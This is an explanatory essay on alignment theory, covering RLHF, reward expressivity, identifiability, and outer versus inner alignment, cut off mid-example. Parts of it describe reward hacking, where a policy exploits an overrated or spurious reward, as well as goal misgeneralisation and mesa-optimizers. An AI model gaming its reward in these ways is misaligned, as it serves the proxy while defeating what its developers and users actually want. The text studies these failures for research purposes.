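# Impossibility results about objectives and failures of optimisation in AI alignment

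## What does it mean to say that an alignment failure lies in the objective?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act as the people concerned want them to. Engineers choose a numerical objective for a modern AI system, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. This can go wrong in two ways. The objective may reward the wrong behaviour, in which case better training won't fix the problem and may make it worse. Or the objective may be fine but training falls short of it, because there was too little data, the model was too small or the algorithm got stuck. A chatbot could give the same bad medical answer in either case, but the first problem calls for a new objective and the second for more data or a bigger model.

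Researchers have also proved impossibility results, theorems showing that no objective or method of a certain type can always deliver what people want. How much such a theorem matters for a real system depends on which of the two failures it concerns and what its proof assumes.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses its actions or responses. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action or response in each situation. Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that uses rewards to learn policies, usually works with a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The aim is to find a policy that maximises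 the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on.

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that many methods then drop the sequence of steps. These methods treat each prompt as independent of the others and optimise only for a high-reward response.

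The *true objective* is what the people concerned want, and it is the standard for judging the system. The *proxy* is the objective that training uses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the two. Their main example is a self-driving car. People want it to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula, so engineers train it to imitate recorded human drivers. Many human drivers roll through stop signs, so a car that imitates them perfectly will too.

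Some tasks have no such gap. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, with a sound proof checker assigning the reward. A valid proof earns the reward and is also what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is more pessimistic about automatic checking, because a reward for correct final answers ignores the reasoning that led to them. They can both be right, since there is no gap if people only want the proof, but there may be one if they want an answer reached by faithful reasoning.

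Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a mismatch between proxy and intention is inevitable because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave edge cases open. This is a good reason to expect a gap in a general-purpose chatbot, but it hardly proves that every task has one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, treats divergence between proxy and target as a possibility to measure, which seems the safer starting point given the proof checker.

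All of this assumes that there is a true objective to measure against. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that a stable one exists, because values differ between people, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI systems. Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards. Setting the standard before looking at the behaviour avoids this second problem. Theorists usually do this with a utility function U, which assigns each outcome a number for how good the people concerned consider it. Whether a single function can represent anyone's wishes is a separate and difficult question.

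### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of building a proxy for language models. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers to get the starting model, π_ref. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change, and the rater preferred this second answer.

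To get from choices to numbers, engineers assume the *Bradley-Terry model*. For a prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, usually a language model that outputs a single number, by searching for the r that makes the observed choices most probable.

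In the last stage, training adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy moves away from it. Without this *KL penalty*, the policy can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, which is one form of reward hacking. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

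This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the quantity to maximise, for a single prompt, as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best choice is π = π*.

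The best policy weights each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), rather than always picking the response with the highest reward. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1 and are equally likely at the start. With β = 1, the exact optimum gives A 24% of the time, B 67% and C 9%. With β = 0.1, it gives B more than 99.99% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without training a separate reward model. Solving the formula for r gives β·log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on differences in reward, so engineers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO still assumes a single scalar reward and the Bradley-Terry link between rewards and choices, so dropping the reward model does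 not fix a fault in those assumptions.

### A test for objective-level failure

An alignment failure lies in the objective if it would remain even without the practical limits of training, given unlimited data of the same kind, a model that can represent any policy, and an algorithm that always finds the exact optimum. Such a failure is an *objective-level failure*. Data "of the same kind" contains the same form of feedback from the same people, but it can cover every situation the system will meet. If several policies tie for the optimum and only some of them behave badly, the failure still counts, because the objective doesn't exclude the bad ones.

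The self-driving car's rolling stops remain under the test, but another failure that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe does not. Suppose one model predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than its rival, but in front of a rare hazard puts a 50% probability on hitting it. If the hazard turns up once in a million moments, the mistake adds less than a millionth to the average loss, so a tiny gain on wide roads outweighs it and the more dangerous model scores better. But a model with unlimited capacity doesn't have to do worse at hazards to do better on wide roads. It can imitate the human drivers in the data exactly, so if they steer round hazards, it does too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that such failures can persist with no estimation or optimisation error. They are right, but their minimum is over a given class of models, so limited capacity may still be the cause.

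RLHF needs more care because its proxy is itself learned. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) writes the learned reward as true utility plus an error, so the policy update has one part that raises utility and another that raises the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts a similar split into the closed-form optimum, with a reward of αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true chance that a response is acceptable and s is something spurious. If α = 0.9 and two equally acceptable responses differ by 1 in s, exact optimisation multiplies the odds in favour of the one with higher s by 1.1 when the KL penalty has weight β = 1, and by about 150 when β = 0.02.

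For the last stage alone, this is an objective-level failure, since exact optimisation makes it worse. Whether it is one for the whole pipeline depends on where s comes from. If the reward model saw too few comparisons, more of them will correct the error. If the raters themselves prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, the failure will remain even with unlimited comparisons from the same raters.

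### Dividing up the loss

Statisticians have a standard way of dividing what training loses by its own measure. Maier and colleagues use it against what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model really does optimise its training objective. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f over the situations it will meet in use, and consider four models:

- f*, the best of all possible functions
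- f_class, the best that the chosen architecture can represent
- f_data, the one within that architecture with the lowest loss on the training data
- f_out, the one that training actually delivers

The excess loss is then

L(f_out) − L(f*) = [L(f_out) − L(f_data)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_class) − L(f*)].

In order, the brackets are the *optimisation error*, the *estimation error* and the *approximation error*.

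Maier and colleagues state that none of these errors can be negative, and that a single nonzero error refutes the assumption. This is wrong for the optimisation error. f_data has the lowest loss on the training data, but a model that stops short of it may have a lower loss in use, which is why engineers often stop training early. If the losses in use of f*, f_class, f_data and f_out are 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.15, the excess of 0.05 is the sum of 0.02 approximation error, 0.08 estimation error and −0.05 optimisation error. With other numbers, nonzero errors could cancel completely. The broader argument still holds, because the total cannot be negative and will rarely be zero in practice. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) instead measures optimisation error on the training objective, where overfitting cannot make it negative, and keeps a separate term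 for the difference between training and use.

None of these errors touches the difference between the proxy and what people want. For that, the yardstick has to be U:

total loss in U = [U(true optimum) − U(proxy's optimum)] + [U(proxy's optimum) − U(trained policy)].

We call the brackets the *objective gap* and the *training gap*. Suppose A, B and C have true utilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the proxy rewards are the same as before, and β is so small that the proxy's optimum is simply B.

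| Trained policy gives | Proxy reward | True utility | Objective gap | Training gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the trained policy gives C, the objective accounts for 0.2 of the 0.8 lost utility and training accounts for 0.6. Better training would raise utility from 0.2 to at most 0.8. If training produces A by accident, the training gap is −0.2 and cancels the objective gap, so the system looks perfect because weak optimisation has hidden a bad objective. When the next version is trained better, it moves to B and utility falls.

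The policy that gives A scores one unit below the best policy on the proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that, in general, a bound on excess training loss does not bound the loss in what people want. The KL penalty is also part of the proxy. With β = 1, the exact optimum still gives C 9% of the time, so a fault in training is not the cause.

### What an impossibility result proves

An impossibility result of this sort shows that every method in some class fails some requirement in at least one case. That case may differ from one method to another, and a method that fails in one case may meet every requirement in all the others.

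Kenneth Arrow's theorem about collective decisions is the classic model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts, Arrow investigated which of a class of methods for turning individual preferences into collective ones satisfy five axioms. With two or more people and three or more alternatives, none of them satisfies all five. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two alternatives.

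That is one way out of an impossibility result: restrict the cases. Another is to admit information or methods that the class left out, and the last is to weaken the requirement. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove a theorem that shows how this works. An AI gives advice in a contest between a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests. Three requirements cannot hold together:

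- The advice always lets the defender work out a best strategy.
- In at least one contest, the advice does not let the attacker do the same.
- Both sides get the same advice, with everything they need to interpret it.

The proof uses the fact that, in almost every contest of this type, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a system of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker can solve such a system and can compute whatever the defender can. Any advice that lets the defender find its best strategy therefore also lets the attacker find its own.

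The proof depends on the assumption that the advice is public. Without that assumption, any two of the requirements can hold together, as long as the attacker needs advice. To keep the advice private, an AI company could vet its users or encrypt the advice so that only the defender can read it. The AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim of harassment, for example, could easily answer, although an attacker may decide that impersonating a victim is worth the effort. Alternatively, the AI could meet a weaker requirement by giving advice that yields only an approximately optimal strategy.

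The answer also depends on the case. Mattsson and colleagues also study players who lack information rather than computing power, using a game with four equally likely states of the world. Always telling both players the state gives the defender an expected payoff of 1/2, the same as giving no advice. Telling them only in the two states where the knowledge favours the defender raises the payoff to 3/4.

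Better training would not prevent the loss in the original theorem, because the AI already has unlimited computing power. A better proxy would not prevent it either, because the theorem lowers the best result that any policy can achieve. The loss is therefore part of neither the objective gap nor the training gap. So some failures that remain under the test come from a bad proxy, while others come from demands that no policy can meet.

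Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable in general, but accepts that worst-case theorems about verifying AI systems do not rule out verifying restricted systems or properties that are easy to check.

### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers have an older pair of terms, *outer alignment* and *inner alignment*, for nearly the same distinction. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) considers trained networks that themselves search through options for one that scores well by some internal criterion. It calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, its criterion the *mesa-objective*, and the objective of training the *base objective*. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

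In one toy example, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and either earns full reward in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned to head for red things walks competently to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The failure does not lie in the objective, because data that covered every situation would include blue doors, and the reward function already scores those correctly.

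Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that once outer alignment holds, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimisation. A badly behaved policy is either optimal for its training objective in its training environment, in which case the objective and environment together permit the bad behaviour, or it is not optimal, in which case the optimiser fell short. A critic replied that training never matches deployment exactly, so this definition makes practically every failure in deployment an outer one. Wentworth then made generalisation error a separate condition, so that outer alignment, no generalisation error and full optimisation together give alignment. The logic of the argument still held, and the disagreement turned out to be largely about whether "the objective" includes the training environment.

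Hubinger's later definition, in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), is closer to the test. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is aligned in its aims. Commenters asked which distribution the infinite data came from, and one objected that a model could score perfectly on a finite dataset by memorising it. Hubinger replied that the model must give the optimal output for every input it actually receives, in training or deployment.

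In the strict sense, inner alignment applies only to a network that contains an optimiser, while any model can have a training gap. Maier and colleagues blur this distinction by using "inner misalignment" for every shortfall from the best possible function. The essay *On the Confusion Between Inner and Outer Misalignment* departs from the test by defining outer alignment relative to what a particular AI can do. An objective with a disastrous optimum may then count as outer aligned if the AI is too weak to find that optimum.

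Turner (2022), in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem into Two Extremely Hard Problems*, rejects the plan of first writing down what people want and then making an AI care about exactly that. Turner sees a loss function as a tool that shapes the network during training and need not express what anyone wants. The policy that landed on A is a small example, because it behaved correctly even though its proxy was wrong. An objective gap is a fact about exact optimisation, and experiments have to determine how close a real system comes to that.

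## Can a reward function express what people want?

Even if people know exactly what they want and training is perfect, engineers still have to express that wish as a reward function. For some wishes this is impossible, because every reward function would rank some behaviour wrongly.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what information the signal can use. Most algorithms use a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action. A delivery robot can get such a reward for reaching the door, but the reward can't be reduced because the robot scratched a car on the way, unless the state records the scratch.

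### Wishes about combinations of actions

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can capture in a finite environment. They define a task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is not
- an ordering of policies from better to worse
- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length

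For each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. The proof uses a two-state environment where the agent should take a different action in each state. Requiring the same action in both states works equally well as an example.

Suppose a program fills two blanks in a document with either "colour" (action 1) or "color" (action 2). The state records only which blank the program has reached. It visits each blank once whatever it does, and people want the same spelling in both. Let J(i,j) be the total reward for taking action i in the first blank and action j in the second. Ignoring discounting, a Markov reward r gives

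J(i,j) = r(blank 1, i) + r(blank 2, j).

It follows that

J(1,1) + J(2,2) = J(1,2) + J(2,1),

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If the two matching policies are both optimal, with total M, then the right-hand side is 2M. Neither mismatched policy can score more than M, so both must score exactly M and are optimal too. It doesn't help to let the matching policies have different scores, because they still can't both beat both mismatched ones.

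The obstacle disappears if the state also records the first spelling. The reward can then be 1 when the second spelling matches the first and 0 otherwise, so matching policies get 1 and mismatched ones get 0. The equation no longer holds, because the first action now affects which state comes next.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable Markov reward exists. For a given policy, let ρ(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of ρ(s,a)·r(s,a) over all states and actions, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest margin. If no positive margin is possible, no suitable reward exists. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

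The algorithm was tested on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not a sample of what people want, so these shares are little evidence about real tasks, but the results show that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

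A task with only one acceptable policy is much easier to express as a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. An engineer who doesn't mind which spelling the program uses can give a reward of 1 for each "colour". The objective gap is then zero, although the reward doesn't express the engineer's original wish.

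Skalse and Abate still want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum. For example, a reward for using "colour" gives 1 to a document with one "colour" and one "color", but 0 to a document that consistently uses "color", so training that falls short of the optimum may settle on the inconsistent one.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

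People often have several objectives, each with its own reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several reward functions only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priority for one objective over another, or the goal of maximising one while keeping another above a threshold.

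A reward function also can't express the goal of maximising the lowest of several expected totals. For example, if one action adds 1 to objective A and another adds 1 to objective B, choosing between them by coin toss gives each objective an expected total of ½, while always taking the same action leaves one objective at 0. But under any weighted sum of the objectives, the coin toss scores the average of the two actions, so it can never be the single best policy.

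Risk causes a different problem. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a gamble with a 50% chance of 11 and a 50% chance of nothing to a guaranteed 5. Economists model people who would rather have the 5 by applying a function such as the square root to the total reward, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. With the square root, the guaranteed 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

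Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can make this change in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, their totals differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward can't reflect. Skalse and Abate note an exception for environments that branch like a tree, where only one route leads to each state, so the state reveals everything that has happened.

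Other wishes concern what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. In a known environment, an engineer can penalise the states from which the agent can't return to the start. No single reward does this in every environment, because whether the agent can return from a given state depends on the environment.

### Objectives with different discount rates

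A weighted sum can also fail if the objectives treat the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. On the first day, the plans have these values:

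| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice tomorrow, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no Markov method of combining objectives with different discount factors can satisfy all of the following conditions. The method must work for any objectives and give each of them some weight. The combined preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and not change over time. Together, these conditions would require the combined discount factor to equal that of every objective.

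The solution is to make the weights depend on history by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. This adds only one number per objective to the state. But the first day's preferences then control the agent forever, which is hard to justify if people's preferences change or if the objectives belong to different people. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade, although this makes the agent somewhat less consistent.

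### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a reward can express. They start with preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
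- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a chance of A and otherwise C is better than the same chance of B and otherwise C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks all gambles in the order of preference. A history-dependent reward can then always express these preferences, because the reward for each step can equal the change in u at that step.

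A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*. Adding the same step t before two histories A and B must multiply the difference in their utility by a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

The spelling wish breaks this axiom because "colour" is the better second word after "colour" but the worse one after "color", and multiplying by a factor that is never negative can't reverse a preference. Applying a square root to the total reward and combining different discount rates also break only the fifth axiom, so a history-dependent reward can express both. This can take a lot of resources, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If the state has to record all of them, estimation error may bring the problem back.

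Memory doesn't help with a wish that breaks Independence, such as a limit on average harm. Suppose expected harm must not exceed 0.5. Option A has a benefit of 1 and no harm, B has a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, and C has neither benefit nor harm. A is better than B, because B exceeds the limit. But a coin toss between B and C just meets the limit and has an expected benefit of 1.5, so it is better than a coin toss between A and C, which has an expected benefit of 0.5. This wish needs separate rewards for benefit and harm. If the limit applies to each run instead of the average, a history-dependent reward can penalise every run that exceeds it.

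Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty with penalising variance to the fifth axiom. A larger state does recover the best policy in their example, but it can't recover the whole ranking, because penalising variance breaks Independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a guaranteed 1 beats a guaranteed 0, but a 50% chance of 1, and otherwise 0, scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and loses to a guaranteed 0.

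Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several Markov rewards, each with a minimum total, can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that policies in the two groups differ in how often they take some action in some state. For the spelling wish, one reward could be 1 for "colour" in the first blank and −1 for "colour" in the second, and the other reward could be its exact opposite. If both totals must be at least 0, the only deterministic policies that pass are the matching ones. However, a program that tosses a coin at each blank also has expected totals of 0, and it mismatches half the time. Memory is a better solution here than more rewards, which can't exclude this program because its expected total on any Markov reward is halfway between those of the two matching policies.

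Strict priority for safety violates the Continuity axiom. Suppose a catastrophe has a utility of −1,000,000 and the agent can choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble worth 1 if nothing goes wrong. It will gamble if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never to zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that two numbers are enough to express this priority if the agent compares the probability of safety first and uses expected utility only to break ties. There is still a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But few people would want this rule applied literally, since a self-driving car would never leave the garage if staying there were even slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off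 is acceptable.

Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a Markov reward has no way to represent values that people cannot compare. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat the choice of axioms as an open question and list constrained, risk-sensitive and strictly prioritised objectives among those that go beyond Markov rewards.

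### What follows for language models

A language model writes its response in small pieces called tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes at the end. The reward can therefore depend on every word of the response and still be Markov. For example, a reward model can check that a response spells a word the same way both times. The reward can also express aversion to risk, because tokens are only added and so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The impossibility proofs for Markov rewards therefore don't explain why a language model fails within a single response.

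The same problem arises across conversations. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for the same advice, in prompts that differ only in the person's name. Two answers are equally good, as long as both users get the same one. Standard RLHF scores each response separately, so the average reward is a sum with one term per prompt, like the spelling program's total with one term per blank. If both consistent policies are optimal, so are the two that treat the users differently. The KL penalty doesn't help, because it is also a sum over prompts, and the chatbot has no access to the other conversation. Engineers could choose one answer and reward only that, or score the two responses together.

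The KL penalty does help when people want random behaviour. If they want a chatbot to simulate a fair coin, equal rewards for "heads" and "tails" aren't enough, because always answering "heads" is also optimal. With a KL penalty and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the fair coin becomes the only optimum. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) studies a similar bonus for randomness and shows that it conflicts with Independence if the axiom covers the agent's own random choices, but not if the axiom covers only chance events in the environment.

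Modal tasks remain difficult for language models that act as agents. Suppose an engineer wants an agent never to do anything irreversible, and the agent deletes a file. The same transcript could come from a computer with a backup or from one without, so no reward based on the transcript alone can be right in both cases. If the agent has to look for a backup before it deletes anything, the transcript will show whether one exists.

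## What can unlimited choices and comparisons reveal about a reward function?

Even when some reward function expresses what people want, engineers still have to find it. Writing it by hand is hard, so they often infer it from what people do or from which of two options people prefer. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this inverse problem for control systems in 1964, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

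A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data leaves only one candidate. Usually it is *partially identifiable*, meaning a family of rewards fits the data equally well. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything an optimal person might do. More data of the same kind can't shrink the family. This ambiguity does no harm if every reward in the family leads to the same good behaviour, but the result is an objective-level failure if some reward leads to bad behaviour.

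### Two rewards, one behaviour

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of changing a reward without changing which policies are optimal. It is known as *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

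Over a whole trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first of these terms shrinks to zero as n grows. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). Every policy does too, so their ranking stays the same.

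Suppose a woman drives her wheelchair between her house and her garden, and engineers want the wheelchair to learn from her driving where to take her. Each hour she either stays where she is or moves to the other place. Let γ = 0.5, and let Φ be 0 in the house and 4 in the garden.

| Action | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the house | 1 | 1 |
| Go out | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 |
| Stay in the garden | 3 | 3 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 1 |
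| Come in | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 |

Under R, staying in the garden forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. From the house, going out and staying out is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, and staying in forever is worth 2, so she goes out. Under R′, the garden is worth 2 instead of 6, but going out is still worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying in is still worth 2. She therefore behaves the same way under both reward functions, but for different reasons. Under R she loves the garden, while under R′ she likes it no more than the house but enjoys going out and hates coming in.

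Her choices don't distinguish the two rewards even if she sometimes makes mistakes. *Boltzmann rationality*, a common model of a noisy decision-maker, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of taking that action and then behaving optimally, and λ sets the amount of noise. Shaping lowers Q by the same amount for every action in a state, so the probabilities don't change. With λ = 1, she leaves the house 62% of the time under either reward.

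### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. Shaping and *redistribution* are two sources of ambiguity. Redistribution raises the reward for one of an action's possible outcomes and lowers it for another, while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

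| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for steps that no trajectory can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
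| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

In this table, noisy comparisons surprisingly reveal more than perfect ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people choose one option over another shows how much higher its reward is. If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal which option has the higher reward, but not how much higher it is.

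The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a single decision has three possible outcomes, and people always prefer the best to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit these preferences, as do 3, 2 and 0. A coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected reward of 1.5, so it is better than a guaranteed middle outcome under the first set of rewards and worse under the second. Asking people to compare gambles as well as outcomes distinguishes the two. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless choices between gambles over whole trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards on unreachable steps.

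Noisy comparisons are this informative only if the noise has the right form. If raters pick the better response 90% of the time however large the gap in reward is, their choices reveal only the order of the responses. An engineer could notice this, because when A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, while these raters would still pick A 90% of the time. The result for fragments also relies on comparisons that real raters might find strange, such as whether a single step is better than nothing.

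In RLHF for language models, raters usually compare responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model then leaves one unknown constant per prompt, which is harmless because the language model only has to choose between responses to that prompt. An unknown noise level can cause problems, but Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer knows it. If engineers assume the wrong level and infer rewards half as large as they should be, the effect on the policy is the same as doubling the KL penalty. The analysis also assumes that the comparisons reflect one reward function. When raters disagree, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which response has the higher average utility.

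Skalse and colleagues consider the remaining ambiguity harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer in the intended use. If engineers only want an optimal policy for the environment where they collected the data, every source in the table is good enough except noiseless comparisons, which fall short for the reason the coin toss illustrates.

If training might stop short of the optimum, the reward function needs to rank all policies correctly, which is more demanding than getting only the optimal ones right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that noisily rational behaviour reveals the whole ranking, but optimal behaviour doesn't, except in trivial cases. For example, if someone always chooses the best of three routes, an observer can't tell which of the other two is worse. A noisily rational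 traveller sometimes takes those two as well, and takes the worse one less often, so the observer can rank them.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the engineers have learned R′ as a number for each state and action, and in the house it gives 1 for staying and 2 for going out. If the garden door is then locked, trying to go out leaves the wheelchair in the house. Under R, the wheelchair should stay put, because staying earns 1 and pushing at the door earns 0. Under R′, pushing at the door earns 2 every hour, so the wheelchair will keep pushing forever.

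The engineers could let the reward also depend on where the wheelchair ends up. But she never tried a locked door while they were watching, so they can't learn anything from her behaviour about the reward for a failed attempt.

The problem can also arise when every outcome has already occurred in training. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. If it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land to the right, above right or below right. The other three directions work the same way. These two rewards fit their example:

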